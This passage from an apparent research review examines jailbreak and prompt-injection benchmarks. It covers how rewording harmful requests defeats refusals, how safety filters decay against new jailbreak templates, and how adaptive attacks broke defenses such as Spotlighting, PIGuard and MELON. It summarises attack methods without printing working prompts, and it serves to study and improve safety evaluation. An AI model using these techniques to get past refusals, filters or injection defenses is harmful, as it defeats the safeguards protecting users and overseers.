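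StrongREJECT, also from February 2024, has 313 requests in six categories. Its grader gives partial credit for how useful a reply would be to someone with bad intentions:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and rates 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues designed this formula because many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced nonsense. They compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's grader and HarmBench's were each off by about 0.01. An attack success rate from 2023 may therefore differ from a later one just because the grading improved.

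All three sets remain in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardized benchmark. The cloud company Ubicloud used HarmBench to compare four recent models, three of which refused 96% to 99% of the requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

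### The same requests in different words

Golchin and Wetter noticed that the requests are full of phrases like "without getting caught", which someone planning a real crime would have little reason to type. They suspected that models were refusing because of this conspicuous wording rather than the harm.

To test this, they removed near-duplicates, which cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. They also used HarmBench's 200 plain requests and the 288 StrongREJECT requests that didn't come from AdvBench. GPT-5.1 rewrote each request to remove the conspicuous wording while keeping the harmful aim and the details. Ten models then responded to both versions. For StrongREJECT, one model was no longer available, so another replaced it.

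GPT-5.1 also graded the replies, using a stricter standard for the rewritten requests. A reply to an original request counted as a success for the attacker if it was unsafe. A reply to a rewritten request had to be unsafe, judged by the original aim, and its details also had to work in the real world.

| Set | Requests | Attack success, original | Attack success, rewritten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
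| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 0.04 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 0.13 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 0.04 |

The original scores were also a poor guide to which models would do best on the rewritten requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the fewest original HarmBench requests, 0.5% each, and with the most rewritten ones, 89% and 83%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two scores was about −0.1. Some of this mismatch is noise, because the rewritten scores were fairly close together and each has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Still, a customer comparing models by their public HarmBench scores would have learned almost nothing about how they handle disguised requests.

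The rewrites were an attempt to get past refusals, not a matched fresh form, so the last column of the table doesn't measure retained signal. Many also moved the request out of the real world, for example into a game, so a model may have complied because it treated the request as fiction. No comparison changed only the wording, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from wording alone.

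Another weakness is that GPT-5.1 was both rewriter and judge, so it might miss cases where its rewriting changed a request's aim. Golchin and Wetter checked its grades against human ones, which reduces this concern. The ten models are also not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Golchin and Wetter then let GPT-5.1 try again on the requests that had failed, using its earlier failures as a guide. Within five rounds, every model complied with at least 90% of each set. These later rounds are an adaptive attack, so they show how well a persistent attacker can do, not how well the public sets measure refusal.

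### What a test at release would have shown

The gap has three plausible explanations. Developers may have trained their models on the public requests. Safety training may have taught models to react to the general style of such requests, whether or not it included these particular ones. Or the sets may never have resembled the way people actually seek harmful help, in which case that part of the gap isn't decay.

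Training on the public requests was probably not the main cause of the low compliance, because models did not comply with many more of them at release than they do now. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of 388 AdvBench instructions and GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none. The average for these five models, 2%, is lower than the 3.86% that Golchin and Wetter found for newer models. Compliance with StrongREJECT requests must have started near zero too, because Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models from major developers refused.

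HarmBench had more room for improvement. Eight commercial models complied with an average of 10.2% of its plain requests in early 2024, which is almost the same as the 10.55% for the ten models in 2026. Comparing one older and one newer model from each developer gives a more varied picture:

| Developer | Early model, original requests | Newer model, original requests | Newer model, rewritten requests |
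|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 10.0% | GPT-4o: 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Google | Gemini Pro: 11.5% | Gemini 3 Pro: 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 0.0% | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 0.0% | Llama 3.3 70B: 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 7B: 7.0% | Qwen2.5 7B: 21.5% | 81.0% |

Small differences between the two studies' results mean little, because the studies used different graders and Anthropic and Google had filters on the early models that Mazeika and colleagues couldn't switch off. But a model that had learned to refuse these exact 200 requests would be very unlikely to comply with 14% or 21.5% of them. Leakage is more plausible for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused almost all the requests in their original wording.

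Models were also vulnerable to rewording when HarmBench came out. Mazeika and colleagues tested two programs, PAIR and TAP, that use a language model to rephrase a request repeatedly until the target complies. GPT-4 complied with 10.0% of the plain requests, but PAIR raised this to 38.5% and TAP to 43.7%. A fixed set of prompts that TAP had developed using GPT-4 raised it to 66.8%. Much of the weakness that Golchin and Wetter found in 2026 was therefore already present in GPT-4.

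Claude 2 is a counterexample, since it complied with only 2% of the requests under either program. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's later models became easier to fool, because Mixtral, which rephrased the requests in 2024, writes much less well than GPT-5.1, and because Claude 2 had the filter.

A better test would be to give the 2026 rewrites to models trained before the sets existed, such as Llama 2, whose weights are still available. If Llama 2 70B complied with about 80% of the rewritten HarmBench requests, as Llama 3.3 70B did, the gap would have existed when the benchmark was published. If it complied with 40%, later safety training might have made refusals by Meta's models depend more on wording. But Llama 2 might also comply less because it refuses more requests of every kind or is too weak to give a practical answer. Testing it on harmless requests rewritten in the same way would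 help rule out these explanations.

On current evidence, leaked requests are probably a minor cause. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, and both may be right. Golchin and Wetter developed their rewriting on AdvBench and HarmBench, yet it worked just as well on StrongREJECT, which suggests that the models react to a style common to all three. They conclude that developers' private tests and safety training probably rely on the same alarming wording, and some developers also train filters on public prompts. A test written in that style can't detect the problem, because a model that reacts only to alarming words will pass it.

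The sets still measure whether a model refuses when a user openly asks for help with a crime. A model should refuse such requests, and Llama 3.3 70B's 14% on HarmBench is a real failure to do so. But a good score is not evidence that the model would also refuse a user who hides the purpose of the request.

### Maintenance after publication

Few people maintain these tests after release. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, cataloged 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classed the code repositories of 137 (70%) as stale, along with 96 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. An inactive repository often means that nobody is correcting errors or checking whether the test still works, though inactivity isn't always a defect, because a test has to stay the same for scores to be comparable over time.

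Many safety benchmarks are also narrow by design. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% test only for risks their developers defined in advance. Only 34% state which risks they cover or leave out, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how often users make that kind of request. For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed 4.9% of a benchmark's requests for hateful content, and such requests made up about 0.14% of a sample of real conversations. This gives about 7 failures per 100,000 user requests. For self-harm, the same calculation gives about 1 per 100,000. These estimates are more informative than a refusal rate alone, but they are reliable only if users phrase their requests the way the benchmark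 does. If real users are less blunt, the true rates could be much higher.

Benchmark developers may not know whether anyone uses their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers had received little feedback on how others used their benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published tests. Li and colleagues add that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Five people are too few to represent the field, and those who named a topic worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviews covered changes in what counts as harmful but not leakage into training data.

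Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak evaluation based on StrongREJECT, a public test, with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had also introduced harder tests of ordinary harmful requests because its older ones had become "relatively saturated".

The new tests are private, which protects them from leakage but makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 86.8% of its tests on hateful content. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported 100% for the same model. By then OpenAI had merged its hate and harassment tests and traced the low April score to translation requests that its policies allow. OpenAI warns in the July card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies,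 graders and datasets change.

### Generating a new set

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose a way to renew a public test with little human work. They run existing jailbreak programs on HarmBench's 200 plain requests to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They try these prompts on four small open models and keep the 500 that work on the most models. They test every other model on the same 500 prompts, so the results are easier to compare than if a program attacked each model separately. When the test becomes stale, anyone can rerun the process with newer models and attacks.

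The prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models not used to build the test, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own requests. A random 500 prompts from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, so selecting the best prompts accounts for nearly half of the improvement. The test did not seem unfair to relatives of the four small models. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt it without Llama models, the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

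A test that most models fail isn't necessarily better at telling them apart. On HarmBench, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap for 75.6% of model pairs, compared with 71.1% on the new test. Another version of the new test, which spread its prompts evenly over the 200 original requests, had a lower success rate of 73.3% but separated 84.4% of the pairs. Neither version's success rate estimates how often real attackers succeed, because the prompts in both were chosen for working well.

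Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues generated another set of prompts, with none from the first set, to see whether a renewed test would give similar results. The two sets' rankings of the ten models differed in the order of only 4 of the 45 pairs, a correlation of 0.822.

This makes the method a promising source of fresh forms. A researcher could publish one set, keep a second secret, and compare failure rates on the two a year later. But similar rankings don't prove that the sets are equally hard. The first set contains the most effective prompts in the pool, so a second set drawn from the rest may be easier for models to resist. The researcher would need to record the gap in failure rates at release.

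Even then, the comparison would miss some kinds of decay. Both sets come from the same jailbreak programs, so training on the published prompts may help a model resist the secret ones without making it safer against other attacks. Similarly, training on reworded MuSR items raised scores on the unseen half of that benchmark.

Rerunning the process with the same starting requests also doesn't cover harms that were left out of HarmBench in 2024. The experiments covered only English requests and known attack methods. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues stress that the method doesn't replace red-teaming, where testers can look for attacks that nobody has published yet.

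## Collected jailbreak prompts and the filters trained on them

Many companies back up a model's own refusals with a filter, a separate and usually smaller model that screens conversations for harmful content. Filters can easily spot plain harmful requests but have more trouble with jailbreaks. The most widely shared jailbreaks are templates that work with almost any harmful request. Researchers have gathered these templates from forums and websites into public collections, which are now used to train and test filters.

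### How a filter works

An input filter checks the user's prompt before the main model processes it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The filter typically scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the company blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer jailbreaks but causes more false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about ten harmless prompts for every jailbreak sent, and a filter with a 0.1% rate blocks about one.

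Training a filter requires many prompts labeled as harmful or harmless. Good sources are scarce, so training and test prompts often come from the same ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a filter in commercial use, notes that most research on new jailbreaks contributes an attack but no test set for it. The usual filter benchmarks therefore don't cover jailbreaks that appeared after their release.

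Splitting a collection at random into training and test prompts makes the test too easy, because the same template can appear in both sets with different requests attached. A filter can also learn to recognize the source of a prompt instead of the harm in it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested filters on 17 public datasets, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those 11, a filter could label every prompt correctly just by recognizing which dataset it came from.

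A stricter test than a random split holds out one whole dataset at a time, so the filter has never seen the source of the test prompts. According to research summarized in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), random splits overstate a standard measure of filter quality by several points compared with this test. That error already exists when a developer publishes the score, so it isn't a loss of validity after publication.

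### Ten filters on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public sources and 145 written for the study. Every filter was less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests that the filters may have been trained on the public prompts, and recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalize.

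Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public part has 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300, and the new part has only 10 out of 145. A useless filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Young also reports each filter's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts each one caught:

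| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points nearly disappears because it missed most of the harmful prompts, both public and new. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of both the public and the new harmful prompts. Its small gap is little evidence of quality, since it classified only 65.7% of the harmless prompts correctly and in 11.1% of cases answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a gap of 37.9 points but would be a better choice, since it scored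 nearly as well on the new prompts (46.9%) and classified 88.0% of the harmless ones correctly.

Qwen3Guard-8B's gap is still more than 50 points on harmful prompts alone. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Contamination could explain it, but the new prompts also weren't matched to the public ones in style. The public prompts are mostly blatant requests and role-play templates. More than half of the new ones present the request as corporate security work or academic research, and Young chose these styles expecting them to get past filters.

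Some of the new prompts are also so mild that a filter might be right to allow them. One asks for household safety information, and another pleads for a refund after a store's deadline. Young reports almost perfect agreement between the people who labeled the prompts, but a filter's developer may have used different criteria for what to block.

Results on the public prompts also suggest that style matters. On average, the filters misclassified 57% and 55% of the prompts in the two public jailbreak collections, compared with 9% to 28% for categories of plain requests from a public benchmark. All of these prompts were available for training, so availability alone doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. Qwen3Guard-8B may still have memorized many of them, and Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination or rule it out. A better test would use new role-play templates as blatant as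 the old ones, much as GSM1k copied the style of GSM8K. A filter should do worse on the new templates if it had memorized the public ones, but not if it is merely weak against professional-sounding requests.

### A filter left unchanged for nine months

Young's results come from a single point in time, so they can't show how fast a filter test loses validity. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a filter on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

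The 5.5% miss rate assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the company had tolerated 1%, the filter would have missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. The filter's confidence in its hardest cases declined gradually. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, its average miss rate was 4.2%, closer to the final rate than to the first, which suggests much of the rise came early. But the average varied by about 2 percentage points either way when Piet and colleagues repeated the training, so a steady rise, which would average about 2.9%, is also possible.

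Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a decay curve, but the half-life depends heavily on the measure. The filter's miss rate rose from 0.2% in the first month to 5.5%, so the retained signal is 0.2 / 5.5, or about 0.04, which implies a half-life of about two months. The share of jailbreaks caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%, and at that rate it would take more than nine years to halve. The miss rate matters more for safety, but its starting value is very uncertain. The data contain about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 0.2% is about one missed prompt. If the filter had missed three, the half-life would be more than three months.

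Most of the attack traffic is also simulated. Piet and colleagues would have preferred real traffic from AI companies, but privacy restrictions made that impractical. Instead, they used 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, to reconstruct the votes for 76 templates. For each day, they drew ten templates at random. Half the draws favored templates with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and half favored templates that were gaining votes fastest. No template could be drawn before the day its vote total peaked. This produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks.

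The other 900 or so came mainly from forums, chat groups and prompt-sharing sites, where people had posted them on known dates. Nearly all the templates lacked a harmful request, so Piet and colleagues attached one from a fixed pool. The harmless prompts were real messages to chatbots.

The curve therefore tracks the popularity of templates, not attacks that people are known to have sent. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, so the 3,900 jailbreaks provide much less independent evidence than 3,900 unrelated prompts would. The last month's misses total about 21 prompts, and one or two popular templates could account for most of them. The harmful requests came from the same pool all year, so the data also don't measure the effect of attackers asking for different things.

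This decline happened because the first month's prompts became less representative of what people were using, not because the filter was published. Piet and colleagues attribute the change in jailbreaks to AI companies training their models to resist the old ones, and they assume that attackers don't know about the filter. Attackers who study a filter and work around it could make its test results outdated much faster.

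### What retraining recovered

Piet and colleagues then retrained the filter every week on all the prompts collected so far, using the filter's own labels for the new ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the average miss rate fell from 4.2% to 0.3%, about as low as when they retrained it with correct labels. In the last month, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

Retraining worked because the popular templates changed slowly. The filter recognized most new templates by their resemblance to old ones, and could then learn what was different about them. The simulation probably makes retraining look somewhat better than it would in practice, since a filter that catches a template once gets many more chances to catch it. The first month of human labels also mattered. A filter that started with only one week of labeled data and was retrained monthly caught 95.6% of jailbreaks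 at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% without retraining.

Retraining a filter on its own labels also doesn't help it catch attacks it can't recognize. Piet and colleagues tested a self-trained filter on prompts from two automatic jailbreak generators that had not contributed to the data. It caught 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other. It would have labeled the rest harmless and trained on those wrong labels. A filter's miss rate could therefore rise slowly for months and then jump when a new kind of attack spreads.

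They built a second detector for such cases. When a prompt gets a harmful reply, this detector separates the template from the request, attaches ten other harmful requests to the template, and counts the kinds of harmful reply that result. It caught 40% and 59% of the automated attacks. On the main dataset it missed 18.5% of jailbreaks, many of which had not produced a harmful reply.

Other studies have also found that updating a filter helps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) exposed filters to successive waves of unfamiliar jailbreaks. Its own filter reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though one wave took 38. Filters without updates did not improve. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that signals when incoming attacks have changed enough to justify recalibrating a filter. Evaluators could use a similar signal to detect when a fixed set of jailbreaks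 no longer resembles current attacks.

### Reusing old attacks on a new model

A set of jailbreak prompts can also become less informative when the model being tested changes. Developers often save the prompts that worked on one model and try them on the next. If fewer work, the new model may be safer, or it may just be vulnerable to different prompts.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much vulnerability changes when nobody has deliberately improved the training. They started with 75 small models, of about a billion parameters each, that other researchers had trained on 25 mixtures of text. The three models trained on each mixture differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order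 each time. They then gave all 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 replies to each prompt, and had another model judge which replies were refusals.

For one mixture, they trained twelve models, using four orders of the safety examples for each of the three runs. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked reliably on all twelve, meaning each model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. Another 215 (6.7%) worked on none, with each model failing to refuse at most 10% of the time. The other 89% worked on some models but not others, or only some of the time.

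Across all 150 models, Chang and colleagues calculated how often a prompt that worked reliably on one model also did so on another:

| Difference between the two models | Reliable prompts that stayed reliable | Correlation of results across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Order of safety examples only | 75.0% | 0.984 |
| New training run on the same text | 60.9% | 0.811 |
| New training run on different text | 58.7% | 0.779 |

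Most of the change came from retraining the model. Some of the 25% loss in the first row is noise, since a prompt that works about 90% of the time can land above or below the cutoff in 20 tries. The ranking of attacks was even less stable. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model retrained on the same text in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety examples changed.

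These results show how a saved attack set can mislead developers. On average, about 700 of the prompts worked reliably on a given model. About 425 of them also worked reliably on a new run with the same text, and about 275 other prompts replaced the 275 that did not. A developer who had saved only the 700 successes would see 39% of them become less reliable and might conclude that the new model was safer, when it was about equally vulnerable overall. The developer could avoid this mistake by keeping the whole original pool, including the attacks that failed, and running it on both models.

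Safety training can change the results even more. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, the correlation between models from the same training run fell to 0.558. Most of the mismatch was on prompts from the test portion of WildJailbreak, a public collection whose training portion had been part of the original safety examples. Still, models trained with the original examples failed to refuse 49% of all the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for models trained with the replacements. The replacements may have been better training material, but the result shows that training and testing on the same collection doesn't guarantee a good score.

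The researchers also checked HarmBench's jailbreak templates against the data they planned to use for safety training, and discarded 18 of the 114 because prompts built from them matched that data. Anyone who trains on the same public data and tests on HarmBench without this check will have some contamination.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to commercial models. The models in the experiment were small, and the judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its labels give an average non-refusal rate of 53% across the 150 models, but a correction based on human labels lowers this to 28%. The share of prompts that worked on all twelve models is therefore probably below 4.7%. Human labels for four of the models confirmed that separate training runs are vulnerable to different prompts.

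Evidence from larger models supports this, though it can't isolate the effect of retraining. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful aims and found that the three models mostly failed on different ones. Among prompts that the models answered, single attempts at persuasion succeeded between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, depending on the model. A search that repeatedly adapted its attack to the model succeeded 9.7% to 12.1% of the time, so success rates differed much less between models when the attacker could adapt.

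## Published jailbreak defenses under adaptive attack

Papers that propose a jailbreak defense usually report that it stopped most attacks in tests. These attacks are often static, meaning that nobody has adapted them to the defense. Real attackers can study a defense and keep trying until something works. Researchers learned how much adapting attacks matters from image classifiers, several years before chatbots became common.

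### Image classifiers

Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Researchers have proposed many defenses against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defense could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. New attacks that stayed within the limits each paper had set completely defeated six of the defenses and partly defeated a seventh. Four of the defended classifiers mislabeled every altered picture. One of the two remaining defenses trains the classifier on altered pictures. That classifier still labeled 47% of the altered pictures correctly, and the paper's claims held up.

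By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they examined, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. The teams behind these defenses had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and one did not reply when contacted.

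A defense can be broken quickly. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) recorded 2.5 hours of work on a defense that had reportedly detected altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy. By the end, it detected no altered pictures, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Carlini had received the code early from its developers, who then amended the defense in the final version of their paper. This exercise tested only the original version, which had never been as robust as its test suggested, so its failure was not a loss of validity after publication.

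### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models in October 2025. They chose twelve defenses, some against jailbreaks and most against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user's task. They had four kinds of attacker:

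- a program that uses the model's internal calculations to improve an attack
- an attacking model trained by trial and error
- a search program that revises its most promising attempts
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes

For each defense, they used the kinds they thought most likely to succeed.

Eight of the defenses were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar, and some of the material it retrieves contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo comes with its own static attacks, so static and adaptive attacks can be compared directly. The search program could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios.

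| Defense | How it works | Public since | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | March 2024 | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 2023 | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI detector | Filters inputs | 2024 | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | May 2025 | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 2025 or earlier | 0% | 71% |
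| Model Armor | Filters inputs (commercial) | 2025 or earlier | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | February 2025 | 0% | 89% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | July 2025 | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | April 2025 | – | over 80% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | February 2024 | – | 100% |
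| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | 2024 | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 2024 | – | 100% |

The defenses from Spotlighting to MELON were tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Meta SecAlign is itself a model. Meta SecAlign's 2% comes from its developers' tests; Nasr and colleagues measured 5% on their 80 scenarios. A dash means that Nasr and colleagues give no matching static rate, because they didn't test that defense on AgentDojo. Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about the same with no defense.

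AgentDojo's static attacks were weak even against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense. They succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 100% for adaptive attacks, so they would have made any defense look good. Spotlighting barely changed either rate (28% static, 99% adaptive), so most of its gap in the table reflects the weak static attacks rather than attackers working around the defense. MELON and PIGuard reduced the static rate from 30% to zero but the adaptive rate only from 100% to 89% and 71%, respectively, so their static results greatly exaggerated how much they helped.

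Static attacks were even less informative on GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model, where they never succeeded, with or without a defense. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with the Protect AI detector. The static results therefore could not show that Spotlighting helped and that the detector apparently did nothing.

Even the measured success rates of adaptive attacks are probably too low. In 29 scenarios that both the search program and people attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. People had an advantage because hundreds of them could try each scenario, but the best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

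The contest also shows that a broken defense can still slow attackers down. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Spotlighting didn't slow attackers on its task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it. The contest used only one task per defense, and the contestants' skill varied widely, so these figures are rough.

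Some defenses also make the agent less useful. PIGuard had the lowest success rate for adaptive attacks in the table, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

### What knowing the defense added

If attackers succeed only because they have read about a defense, publication made its test results out of date; otherwise, the results were wrong from the start. One of the twelve defenses, MELON, allows a comparison of these two explanations.

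Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MELON* that a hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions no matter what the user asked for. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from injected instructions, and MELON raises an alarm. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks against GPT-4o with MELON and a protective prompt succeeded 0.32% of the time.

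Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Attack | Success with MELON | Success with no defense |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 23% | 35% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% | 100% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | 95% | – |

A search program given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one given the paper and code, so it was 80% as successful. Publication can account for at most the 19-point difference. McLean and Pontiff similarly used the gap before publication to separate out the effect of publication on stock returns.

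The contest supports the same conclusion. Contestants submitted 69 successful attacks against MELON and hundreds against the other defenses, even though the organizers hadn't told them that a defense might be in place.

These results cover only one defense on one model. With 80 scenarios, the 95% range for the 19-point difference is about 8 to 30 points if the two results are independent. Nasr and colleagues also note that the search program's results vary a lot between runs. The program without knowledge of MELON could see how the agent responded to each attempt, so the 76% applies only to attackers who can experiment freely. Success within 800 queries is also a poor measure of speed, so knowing the defense might have saved an attacker a great deal of time in scenarios where both versions of the program eventually succeeded.

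MELON works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run, so publication should hurt it more than it hurts Spotlighting, which relies little on secrecy. Publication may matter more for a filter whose developer releases the weights, because attackers can then test attacks on their own computers undetected.

### How long each defense lasted

The date of a mass test is only an upper limit on how long a defense lasted, because someone might have broken it on its first day if they had tried. Subtracting the dates in the table from October 2025 gives 19 months for Spotlighting and three for Meta SecAlign. The same team broke both at around the same time, so the difference reflects when each defense came out, not how strong it was.

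Earlier tests lower some of these limits. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, broke eight prompt-injection defenses by March 2025. These included the Protect AI detector and a version of sandwiching, both of which Nasr and colleagues reported breaking seven months later, and a defense that, like Spotlighting, marks off untrusted text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) cites a July 2025 attack by Pandya and colleagues that broke both StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign.

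Zhan and colleagues tested two agents on 100 cases, assuming that the attacker had full access to both the agent and the defense. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. With no defense, the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. The Protect AI detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones, depending on the agent. These rates come from small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and attackers of a commercial service would usually have less access.

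In May 2025, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that Spotlighting helped only marginally on Gemini 2.0, even against attacks developed for the undefended model. This lowers the upper limit on how long Spotlighting's published evaluation stayed valid from 19 months to 14, and suggests that attackers didn't need to study Spotlighting to defeat it.

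Averaging such limits would mainly measure how long researchers wait before testing published defenses. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can use dates that give only a limit, but its results would apply to defenses in general only if the twelve defenses were representative.

### Which defenses researchers choose to attack

None of these groups of defenses was a random sample. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of techniques. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on these systems were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers from three major conferences and picked one defense when two relied on the same idea.

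These choices suit each study's purpose, which was to show that existing tests are unreliable, but they are less suited to estimating how many defenses fail. Leaving out the kinds of defense most likely to hold makes the failure rate look higher. Researchers who try to break a defense and fail also have less to publish. However, Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break.

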